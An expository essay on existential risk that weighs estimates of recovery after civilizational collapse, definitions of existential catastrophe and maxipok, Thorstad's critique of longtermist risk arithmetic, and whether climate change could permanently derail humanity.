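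Knowledge could be harder to keep. In a small population, each generation has few teachers, and most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teachers. A large population produces some pupils who become more skilled than their teachers, which makes up for the loss. Rodriguez expects skills to fade while the population is small, especially skills that people learn by practice.

She puts more trust in books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and around 700,000 are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries, and that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. With these books, survivors wouldn't have to rediscover, for instance, that germs cause disease or that rotating crops restores the soil. It would be much harder to relearn a surgeon's or machinist's skills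 from books.

### Fuel and metals

Earlier generations have already used up many of the most accessible resources. *A Happier World* identifies coal as the main concern. It argues that survivors would have to rely on fossil fuels at first, because renewable energy might be hard to recreate, and that 80 million people would find it extremely difficult to industrialize without accessible coal. It gives this as an extra reason to close coal plants quickly.

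Rodriguez is less worried. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle Mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice as much as Great Britain produced in 1850. The coal lies near the surface, so miners don't need very advanced equipment to reach it. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood wherever they had enough trees.

The mine is good evidence that coal would be available after a collapse today. It is weaker evidence about a collapse in a hundred years, because people are still digging the coal out. The mine also wouldn't help survivors on another continent until they could ship coal across an ocean. The disagreement is therefore partly about when the collapse happens and where people survive it.

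Metals would be less of a problem, because much of what earlier miners dug up would be lying in abandoned cities as scrap. Survivors could melt it down long before they could build a blast furnace. Some manufactured parts would save even more time. It took 200 to 300 years of improvements to make the first precise metal screw thread, but survivors could use one good salvaged screw to cut many others. Sulphur would be harder to find, since people have already taken most of it from the easily reached volcanic deposits. Rodriguez thinks survivors could get it from pyrite, a common mineral, once they had relearned the chemistry.

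She guesses that, given both depleted resources and leftover goods, recovery would be between 0.5 and 1.5 times as fast as the original rise of industry.

### From the evidence to a probability

To estimate how long recovery would take, Rodriguez assumes the worst plausible setback, in which people go back to hunting and gathering. They would then have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

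Rodriguez is fairly confident about farming, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently. Industry is harder to judge, since the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing, which would suggest that doing so doesn't take much luck. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez's best guess for the time between farming and industry is 10,000 years. Her pessimistic figure, which treats the British case as unusually early, is 90,000 years.

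She then adjusts for what survivors would inherit. Besides the effect of resources and goods, she guesses that books and other knowledge would speed up recovery by a factor of 1.1 to 2, faster population growth by 1.1 to 3, and surviving institutions and values by 5 to 10. Hostility to technology might slow it slightly. Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. This lowers her best guess for the recovery time to between 100 and 3,700 years, and her pessimistic one to between 1,000 and 33,000.

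The factor for institutions and values has the largest effect on the estimate, and Rodriguez calls it very speculative. Without it, the same multiplication gives a range from about 0.5 to 9, so at the low end industry might take almost twice as long to return as it took to appear the first time.

Last, she compares the recovery time with the risk of natural extinction. Her results match a simple formula for the chance that one random event happens before another. If the average time is R years for recovery and E years for natural extinction, the chance that recovery comes first is E ÷ (E + R). For example, if R is 10,000 and E is 14,000, the chance is 14,000 ÷ 24,000, or about 58 per cent.

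| Time needed to recover | Chance of recovery if natural extinction has a 1-in-14,000 chance each year | Chance of recovery if it has a 1-in-870,000 chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| About 300,000 years, repeating all of human history | 4.5% | 74% |
| 500 to 30,000 years, with industry as slow as the first time | 58% | 99% |
| 1,000 to 33,000 years, the pessimistic guess | 32–93% | 97–99.9% |
| 100 to 3,700 years, the best guess | 81–99% | 99.6–99.99% |

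Both extinction rates are upper limits that other researchers worked out from how long humans have survived. The higher rate is based on the record of *Homo sapiens* alone, and the lower one on the longer record of the whole genus *Homo*. Rodriguez uses the lower rate for her overall estimate of a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery. If the chance of collapse is 10 per cent, the chance of permanent loss is then between 0.001 and 0.3 per cent. With the most pessimistic figure in the table, it would be nearly 10 per cent.

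A more basic limitation is that the method assumes people will recover if they survive long enough, so they can fail only by dying out from natural causes first. It leaves out the special causes that Bostrom asks for, such as a missing resource or a weapon that every new civilization rediscovers. It also leaves out dangers that survivors might inherit from us, including stored weapons and engineered diseases. An estimate of 99 per cent is therefore the chance of recovery if none of these prevents it.

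### The climate after a collapse

Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft. Her main reason is the possibility of extreme, long-lasting warming. Climate change could make recovery harder whether or not it caused the collapse.

She is confident about farming because of how it began. The first farmers in different regions all started within a few thousand years of one another, after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation is that growing crops requires a stable, temperate climate. If so, how quickly farming spread after the ice age is encouraging only for survivors who have a similar climate. In a much hotter world, farming could be far harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

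Rodriguez gives no new probability, but the table gives a rough sense of scale. If the heat stretched recovery to 300,000 years, the chance of success would be 74 per cent even at the lower extinction rate. That leaves a 26 per cent chance of failure, somewhat higher than the one in five used in the example above.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, says in a comment on the script by *A Happier World* that a collapse from which humanity never recovers is unlikely, but nobody can rule it out. He thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's. If such a world reached maturity, it could be a flawed realization, which the maturity standard leaves out.

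### How small a chance of recovery is small enough?

In a case Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian government takes over the world. Its technology and organization make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. She thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe, because such a small chance of escape does little to make up for what people have probably lost.

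If "permanent" meant that recovery was impossible, the takeover would not count, and hardly any other catastrophe would either. Greaves points out that even if humanity died out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate everyone. "Permanent" therefore has to mean that recovery is very unlikely, and the definition has to specify how unlikely.

Greaves, who defines existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, faces a similar choice about how much of that value must be lost. She says that 90 per cent would do as a cut-off, but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is vague. Suppose life under the dictatorship is worth almost nothing, and overthrowing it would restore the future's full value. If the chance of overthrowing it is 1 per cent, the takeover destroys about 99 per cent of the future's expected value, which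 meets both cut-offs. If the chance is 30 per cent, the takeover destroys about 70 per cent, which meets only the 50 per cent cut-off.

The period the chance covers also matters. Greaves's 1 per cent applies to all the time humanity has left. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling in each century would be far less secure. It would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 100,000. Bostrom likewise argues that even a fairly stable plateau or pattern of repeated collapse will probably break over a long enough time. So a regime that looks permanent to everyone living under it may only cause a delay.

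Suppose the unlikely rebellion succeeds. If the definition of an existential catastrophe depends on how things turn out, the takeover was never one, although it had a 99 per cent chance of being one. Under a definition based on the odds at the time, the takeover was an existential catastrophe, and the rebellion was an equally large piece of good fortune. Greaves leans towards the second kind of definition, partly because it explains why people should have tried so hard to prevent the takeover.

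The odds also depend on what people know. In another of Greaves's cases, a resistance movement reasonably hopes to overthrow a world dictatorship, but powerful AI has made this impossible, and only the rulers' inner circle knows. Greaves wants to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and that anyone who later discovers the truth is only learning that it has already happened.

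A loss can be enormous without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates and tortures more people this century than are expected to live after 2200, when life returns to normal. In expected value, this could be as bad as extinction. Greaves suggests adding a permanence condition to exclude such cases, which she considers unrealistic, and to focus on lasting losses. Under the maturity standard, the case never counts, however many people the sadist tortures, because humanity can still reach maturity.

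The choice of cut-off can lead people to overlook a large risk from an ordinary collapse. If a collapse has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and humanity would then have a 20 per cent chance of never recovering, it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of permanent loss. That is twice as much as a separate danger with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yet the collapse falls short of both of Greaves's suggested cut-offs, assuming that recovery would restore everything, so someone who asked only whether it was existential would answer no and might not consider it further.

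## How the definition turns into a ranking of risks

Longtermists turn the yes-or-no classification of catastrophes into a ranking of risks by comparing expected losses. They usually also assume that every existential catastrophe would cause about the same loss, which is nearly the whole value of the future.

If all permanent failures to reach technological maturity are equally bad, existential risks should be ranked by probability alone. A 2 per cent chance of permanent stagnation would then be twice as bad as a 1 per cent chance of extinction, even if nobody dies when progress stops.

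A short, survivable disaster can kill at most the people alive at the time, about eight billion today. Bostrom estimates 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth alone, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of ten billion lives. On these figures, an existential risk of one in a million outranks any such disaster, even one that is certain to happen.

### Parfit's three outcomes

To show why the gap is so wide, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment that Derek Parfit published in 1984. Parfit compares three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

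With eight billion people alive, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds another 80 million deaths. If we count only those deaths, the step from peace to the 99 per cent war is 99 times larger than the step from that war to extinction. If we also count 10¹⁶ future lives that extinction would prevent, and assume that the war's survivors recover fully, the step from the war to extinction is more than a million times larger than the step from peace to the war.

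Parfit's reason was that civilization began only a few thousand years ago, while the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. He thought non-utilitarians could agree, because people who care more about science, art and justice than about total happiness could also expect the highest achievements to lie in the future.

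The comparison depends on what happens after the 99 per cent war. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post about his paper of the same name, the philosopher David Thorstad adds that the survivors could rebuild civilization and probably would. Suppose instead that they have a one-in-five chance of never recovering. The war then destroys a fifth of the future's expected value, and killing the survivors too would destroy the other four-fifths. The second loss is only four times larger than the first, because most of the millionfold difference came from assuming that recovery was certain.

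### Maxipok

Bostrom turns this reasoning into a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't distinguish between an OK outcome reached peacefully and one reached after a billion deaths. It also places no value on making an OK outcome better, a feature that critics attacked in 2026.

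Bostrom says that maxipok is "not a principle of absolute validity", because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. He recommends it to people acting out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He argues that such altruism is scarce, so people should direct it where it does the most good.

Bostrom also distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. No action can completely rule out existential catastrophe. In theory, a change in the state of empty space that began in a distant galaxy could destroy the Earth at any moment. The worst possible result of every action therefore includes our extinction, so someone who followed maximin would choose whatever was most enjoyable in the meantime. Maxipok avoids this conclusion because it depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

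Bostrom mentions a more serious difficulty only in a note, where he says that problems with extremely small chances and infinite values remain unresolved. On his estimate of 10⁵⁰ expected future lives, reducing the chance of extinction by one in 10⁴⁰ would be worth ten billion lives. A project that was almost certain to achieve nothing would then be better than saving everyone now alive. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such trades fanaticism. A risk of one in a thousand doesn't raise this problem in the same way, since people often take precautions against dangers that are about that likely.

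Maxipok relies on Bostrom's full definition of existential catastrophe, and replacing that definition with the maturity standard would change the advice. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of reaching technological maturity, but in half of those cases the result is a flawed realization. Another plan gives a 70 per cent chance of maturity, which includes a 10 per cent chance of a flawed realization. Someone who wanted only to reach maturity would choose the first plan, but someone following maxipok would choose the second because it offers a 60 per cent chance of an OK outcome instead of 45 per cent.

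### Two invented risks

Suppose risk A is a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction this century, and risk B is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, after which humanity recovers fully.

If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the expected loss from A is 0.1 per cent of them, or 10¹³ lives. The expected loss from B is half of a billion, or 5 × 10⁸. A is therefore 20,000 times worse, even though it almost certainly won't happen and B has a 50 per cent chance of happening.

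If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the expected death toll is eight million for A and 500 million for B, which makes B about 62 times worse. Both comparisons use the same probabilities and the same deaths among the living, so people can agree on all the facts about both disasters and still disagree about which risk is worse.

A can be the worse risk even if the future isn't astronomically large. The two risks are equal if extinction would mean the loss of 500 billion lives, because 0.1 per cent of 500 billion is 500 million. With eight billion people alive at a time, each living for 100 years, humanity would reach that total in a little over 6,000 years. Anyone who expects humanity to last longer than that, and gives future lives full weight, should rank A above B.

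B would also be as bad as A if it carried just a 0.1 per cent chance of a collapse with no recovery. Since the disaster in B has a 50 per cent chance of happening, it would have to lead to such a collapse in one case out of 500. Rodriguez puts the chance of never recovering from a collapse at between 0.01 and 3 per cent, a range that includes one in 500. A billion deaths might not cause a collapse at all, but if they did, her estimate is too uncertain to show which risk is worse.

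This calculation treats an unrecovered collapse and extinction as equally bad. Anyone who ranks existential catastrophes by probability alone must do the same. That is questionable on the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, since people could live many of those lives without advanced technology. The collapse is nearly as bad as extinction only if we use Bostrom's larger estimates or think the survivors' lives would be worth very little.

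### From size to priority

Even if A is the larger risk, it may not be the best one to spend money on. Suppose a programme could reduce A by one part in 100,000, saving 100 million lives in expectation. If the same money could halve B, it would save 250 million. The money would then be better spent on B, even though B is 20,000 times smaller.

Tractability, or how much of a problem a given effort can solve, varies greatly between risks. Bostrom points out that any country with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids by itself. Managing the climate may need the agreement of nearly all industrialized and industrializing countries. Giving up a dangerous line of research may require every country to take part, because one defector could undo the work of the rest.

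Some apparent solutions might make things worse. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad notes that Ord opposes research on deflecting asteroids. Mining companies and armed forces would probably use the technology too, and their projects might be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

Neglectedness also matters, because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the easiest steps. Bostrom expects existential risks to be neglected because safety from them is a public good. A country that pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit. Even a world government would capture only the benefits to people already alive, and future people can't pay for the benefits they would receive.

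This is a reason to expect that existential risks as a group receive too little money, but it doesn't identify the most neglected one. How neglected these risks are may also have changed since Bostrom wrote in 2013. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert report that the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700 per cent between 2019 and 2022. Bostrom also warned that new money might go to minor risks that established disciplines already know how to study.

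Indirect risk complicates the ranking. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a one-in-ten-million change in the chance of extinction shifts the expected number of lives by a billion. Bostrom concludes that the effect of saving a billion people on existential risk, whether good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved.

The same reasoning applies to B. The disaster might start a war that humanity does not survive, or leave governments too weak to control dangerous weapons. It might also frighten governments into cooperating, and Bostrom mentions that a major catastrophe could increase support for preventing worse ones. These effects are very hard to predict, but on his assumptions they would probably determine how serious B is.

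### When every century is dangerous

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives is based on the assumption that humanity will probably last for a billion years if it avoids extinction now. Thorstad works out what follows if later centuries are as dangerous as this one. He begins with a simple model he credits to Ord, in which each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. He excludes existential catastrophes that leave survivors.

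The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of every century, weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives the value of the future:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival secures the present century, worth v, and everything after it, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. These two amounts add up to v ÷ r, so the gain is:

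fr × (v ÷ r) = fv

The risk r has cancelled out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove, but the future we save will probably be shorter, and the two effects balance exactly.

If we measure reductions in existential risk in percentage points, high estimates of the risk weaken the case for spending more to reduce it. Cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 19 is worth a twentieth of a century, while cutting it from 2 per cent to 1 is worth ten times as much. This is surprising, because people often cite high estimates as a reason to spend more.

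Thorstad compares the situation to deciding whether to accept a medical treatment. At 34, he would accept an unpleasant treatment with a 50 per cent chance of saving his life, because he could expect many good years afterwards. At 95, he might prefer to spend his remaining time in comfort. A species with a 20 per cent chance of dying out every century is more like the older patient.

Longtermists can object that later centuries may be much better or more populous than this one. Thorstad tests this objection by assuming that each century is worth more than the last. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5 times the present century's value under linear growth and 4.5 times under quadratic growth. If the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, the same reduction is worth 49,950 times the present century's value under quadratic growth. Growth therefore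 makes reducing risk enormously valuable mainly when the risk is already low.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum reply to Thorstad's work, argues that advanced technology might create vast amounts of value in a short time, even if humanity is doomed in the long run. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts Bostrom's figures for emulated minds, which imply that a single century near the Sun could contain far more life than a billion years of biological humans on Earth. It is much weaker for someone who counts only biological humans.

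Thorstad has a related objection to Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) examines three errors in calculations of this kind. As he explained to Pierson and Gibert, one is confusing the risk in a single century with the risk over humanity's whole future. Bostrom's arithmetic is correct if the reduction raises humanity's chance of lasting a billion years. But even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long would require an average risk per century of around one in a million, and removing a tiny part of this century's risk does not bring the average that low.

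### A dangerous period that ends

The usual reply is that the present danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If humanity survives this period, the risk may fall to a very low level and stay there.

In that case, this century's survival is worth much more. The gain from reducing the risk is roughly the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period, and someone removes a tenth of this century's risk. Thorstad's results, in multiples of one century's value, are:

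| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad gives the example of someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on staying alive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

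Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period would restore the case for reducing existential risk, but he doubts that we are in one. People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful technology. Since technology will probably become more powerful, they need to explain why the risk would fall by a factor of thousands and never rise again.

He considers three explanations. One is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as a single community. Thorstad answers that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population. Uniting them with everyone else would multiply the number of people whose safety each government considers by at most twenty, which is far too little.

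An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner offers another explanation. As societies grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so it becomes rational to spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a dangerous period that ends. But in the model, consumption creates the risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. The result also depends on societies spending the ideal amount on safety, but countries have strong incentives to leave the cost to one another.

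The last explanation is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all causes combined. A few colonies on Mars might not survive an engineered disease or a hostile AI that had already defeated everyone on Earth.

Thorstad does not discuss whether AI could end the dangerous period by bringing civilization under one controller able to manage other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, treats this as a serious possibility. It also distinguishes dangers that continue, such as nuclear war, from dangers that come with a single transition. If humanity survives the invention of superintelligent AI, it may not face that risk again every century.

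The same reply objects to assuming a known, constant risk. At a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. If we think the true annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, that chance rises to about 18 per cent, because humanity has a much better chance of surviving at the lower rate. The reply suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though its author admits in the comments that this is a subjective judgement.

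Readers of the forum version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, also debated how unlikely a short dangerous period is. One thought it strange to expect a one-in-five risk to continue century after century, since few dangers in ordinary life do. Another answered that many patterns are possible, including long swings up and down, and that some of them make continued danger more likely than a quick return to safety. The first reader accepted this as a large omission but still thought such general reasoning could not make a short dangerous period extremely unlikely.

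### What happens to the ranking

The earlier comparison between A and B depends on what we assume about later centuries. In the last three rows of this table, each century has eight billion people, who each live for 100 years. The loss from B is 5 × 10⁸ lives in every row.

| Assumption about the future | Expected lives lost to A | Which risk is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ future lives | 10¹³ | A, by 20,000 times |
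| Extinction risk stays at 0.1% a century | 8 × 10⁹ | A, by 16 times |
| Extinction risk stays at 20% a century, including A this century | 4 × 10⁷ | B, by 12.5 times |
| Risk is 20% this century and next, then one in ten million | 6.4 × 10¹³ | A, by 128,000 times |

Constant danger greatly reduces A's lead, and at 20 per cent a century it reverses the order. But a modest chance of lasting safety restores most of the lead. If we give the last row a 5 per cent chance of being right and ignore the value from the other rows, A is still 6,400 times worse than B. This is a strong reply to Thorstad because it requires only some doubt about his view of the future.

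He answers that longtermists can safely make a concession like this once, but not repeatedly. He calls his strategy "shedding zeros" from their estimates. For example, he thinks they expect too many future people, because they ask how many the Earth could support instead of how many children people want. People in wealthy countries now tend to have too few children to maintain their populations. If the long-run population were 80 million instead of eight billion, A's lead would fall from 6,400 times to 64. One or two more concessions of that size would put B ahead. Someone who relies on Bostrom's estimates for space settlement or emulated minds starts with a much larger lead for A, but must defend those estimates.

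The order among existential risks can stay the same in every row. Any two extinction risks this century threaten the same future, however long it is, so a 2 per cent risk is always twenty times worse than A. The order may change if the catastrophes leave different amounts of value behind, as extinction and an unrecovered collapse might. Thorstad's models cover only extinction, and he told Pierson and Gibert that he has no mathematical case against someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but other existential catastrophes are fairly likely and severe.

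## Where the definition places climate change

Climate change meets the maturity standard only if it causes human extinction or a collapse from which technological civilization never recovers. Damage can be both severe and lasting without meeting the standard. Unless people remove it, part of the carbon dioxide from the fuel we burn today will stay in the air for hundreds of thousands of years. Under current policies, the sea could rise by about ten metres over the next 10,000 years. But humanity could still reach technological maturity on a hotter planet with different coastlines.

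Few researchers who have studied the question expect heat or rising seas to kill everyone. They disagree more about whether warming could bring down civilization indirectly, such as through a famine that leads to nuclear war, and whether the survivors could rebuild in a hotter climate.

### How much warming to expect

Each year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' climate plans with the emissions cuts needed to meet the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP's latest Emissions Gap Report projects warming of up to 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies. That falls to 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, and to about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets.

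These estimates are probably above the median. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, explain that warming had a 66 per cent chance of staying below the 2.8°C given in the previous year's edition. ESG Today's *Goal to Limit Climate Change to 1.5°C Out of Reach* gives a median of 2.6°C under current policies, from a separate UNEP report of September 2026. The two figures are consistent if UNEP kept the 66 per cent convention in its latest edition.

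The outlook is slightly worse than in 2025 but much better than in 2015, when the policies then in force pointed to warming of just below 4°C. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the Emissions Gap Report, attributes the worsening since 2025 to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

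Climate modellers have also lowered the top of the range of warming they study. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, will draw on seven new emissions scenarios in its next assessment. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* estimates that these lead to 1.6 to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the previous set. The medium scenario, which assumes policies similar to today's, reaches 2.9°C.

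Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes the modellers' reasons for calling the highest emissions in the old scenarios "implausible": the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. Pielke, a political scientist and long-standing critic of those scenarios, goes further and calls the futures they describe impossible. The modellers were judging emissions, and low emissions don't guarantee low warming.

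Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that temperatures could still easily rise by more than 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate, or if warming makes forests, soils and oceans worse at storing carbon. In the new high scenario, temperatures also keep rising after 2100, and around 2150 they reach the level that modellers had previously projected for 2100. A comparison of risks to humanity's whole future therefore has to include warming after 2100.

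John Halstead, who researched climate change for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, estimated in a 2022 report that current policies would most likely lead to about 2.7°C of warming, with about a 5 per cent chance of 4°C and well below a 1 per cent chance of 6°C. UNEP's latest median estimate is close to his 2.7°C. However, recent temperatures have risen faster than scientists expected, which is some reason to think 4°C is more likely than he supposed.

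Halstead also considered what would happen if people burned all the fossil fuel they could recover. The most likely result would be 7°C of warming, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5°C. He finds it hard to imagine people burning that much, because coal mining would have to improve greatly while progress in clean energy slowed dramatically.

### Lethal heat

People cool themselves mainly by sweating. If the air is too hot and humid, sweat cannot evaporate fast enough, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will eventually die. 80,000 Hours estimates that with 12°C of warming, most of the land where people now live would have at least a few days a year that were too hot to survive. With 13°C, outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in regions that are now temperate.

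Those temperatures are more than four times the warming that UNEP projects for this century. Reaching them would take decades, and people could move to cooler regions or stay in air-conditioned buildings. Heat alone would cause extinction only if it killed people in the coldest inhabited places as well as the hottest.

Much less warming can still kill a great many people. Anderson (2026), in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*, reports a UNEP projection that more than five billion people will face at least a month of extreme heat every year by 2050. Many will be unable to afford air conditioning.

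Heat would also be harder to cope with after a collapse, because air conditioning needs electricity, spare parts and technicians. Evidence that a rich, working civilization could adapt to 5°C or 6°C of warming is therefore less reassuring about the survivors of a nuclear war.

### Crop failure

For a famine to cause extinction, food production would have to fail nearly everywhere and stay low until the last survivors starved. The usual projections are far less severe. Anderson cites a 14 per cent fall in food production by 2050 under high emissions, which would put tens to hundreds of millions of people at risk of malnutrition. Halstead expects food consumption per person to be higher than today's even with 4°C of warming, because better farming will more than make up for the damage.

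These forecasts don't necessarily conflict. Researchers often measure crop losses against a world without further warming, where harvests would have grown more. Food could also become more plentiful on average while the poorest people in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia had less of it.

Average harvests may be the wrong measure, though. Researchers who worry about collapse are more concerned about a sudden shock, such as droughts hitting several major grain regions in the same year. Governments might then ban exports, and countries that rely on imported grain could face hunger and unrest within months. The world economy survived a rough doubling of food prices between 2004 and 2011, but most of the systems that farmers and traders depend on, such as shipping and finance, were still working then. That episode is weaker evidence about a shock that arrives during a war or after several bad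 years.

Economic models are also somewhat reassuring. Halstead reports that studies which add up the damage to each sector find that 4°C of warming would reduce world output by around 5 per cent, while studies which estimate the effect on the whole economy at once find losses of around 25 per cent. If average income would otherwise triple by 2100, even the larger loss would leave people more than twice as rich as they are now. But Halstead accepts that the sector-by-sector models leave out tipping points, conflict and any slowing of technological progress, which are the effects most likely to threaten civilization.

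### Tipping points and runaway warming

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if temperatures stop rising. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by scientists at the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing theirs, which has a central estimate of 1.2°C of warming. Anderson reports that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet may also have passed theirs.

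Some of these changes would be disasters for large parts of the world. Halstead says that if the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, the sea could rise by around five metres over a century and flood many large cities, especially in Asia. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, could also shut down. That would cool and dry the lands around the North Atlantic and probably weaken the monsoons on which farmers in India and West Africa depend. According to Halstead, the chance of a shutdown with 4°C of warming is between 1 and 5 per cent in models, but this is probably an underestimate.

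Neither the loss of the ice sheet nor a failed monsoon would normally meet the maturity standard. People can abandon a coast over a century, at enormous cost, and a failed monsoon leaves the rest of the world's farmland in use. The loss of the ice sheet would be irreversible on any timescale that matters to us, but it would meet the standard only if it caused humanity to lose technological progress permanently.

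Losing clouds could be more dangerous. In some models, the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean break up once carbon dioxide passes 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times today's level. This could add 8°C within years or decades to the 5°C that the carbon dioxide would already have caused. At 13°C of warming, outdoor work in the tropics would become impossible for most of the year. Halstead thinks it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die, and the heat would last for thousands of years. But he found few plausible ways for carbon dioxide to reach 1,200 parts per million, and the new emissions scenarios make that even less likely.

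Runaway warming, in which the oceans boil away, would certainly kill everyone. Halstead reports that in models it begins only at carbon dioxide concentrations of 3,000 parts per million or more, which people couldn't reach even by burning all the fossil fuel he considers recoverable. The Earth has also been more than 17°C hotter than now several times without runaway warming.

Warming can reinforce itself and become considerably harder to stop without continuing indefinitely. For example, frozen ground releases carbon as it thaws. The IPCC projects that by 2100 it will release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide for each degree of warming, with a range of 3 to 41 billion. The central figure equals less than two years of present emissions from human activity. The IPCC has low confidence in the timing and size of the effect, and methane could make it worse.

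### War, migration and weakened institutions

The indirect risk from climate change is the part of its existential risk that comes from making other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. In the scenario researchers discuss most, harvests fail, hungry people move or fight, governments lose control, neighbouring countries join the conflict, and at worst somebody uses nuclear weapons or an engineered disease.

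Researchers broadly agree that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil war than poverty or bad government, but they disagree about how far this will remain true. Wars between major powers matter far more to humanity's future, but few people have studied how warming would affect them.

Halstead doubts that climate change could do much to start a war between the United States and either Russia or China. Those countries are more likely to fight over Taiwan, over an alliance or after a false alarm. He thinks climate could matter more between India and its nuclear-armed neighbours, Pakistan and China, though other causes would still matter more. Others worry more about South Asia, where they imagine a heatwave worse than any so far, followed by migration, rising border tension and an accidental nuclear launch. Smoke from burning cities could then darken the sky and ruin harvests far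 from the war.

A nuclear war that climate change helped cause would meet the standard only if its damage were permanent. If climate change added one percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war, and one such war in a thousand ended in extinction or unrecovered collapse, the indirect risk would be one in 100,000. If one war in ten ended that way, the risk would be one in 1,000. These figures are invented, but the second risk is a hundred times the first only because recovery is assumed to be less likely.

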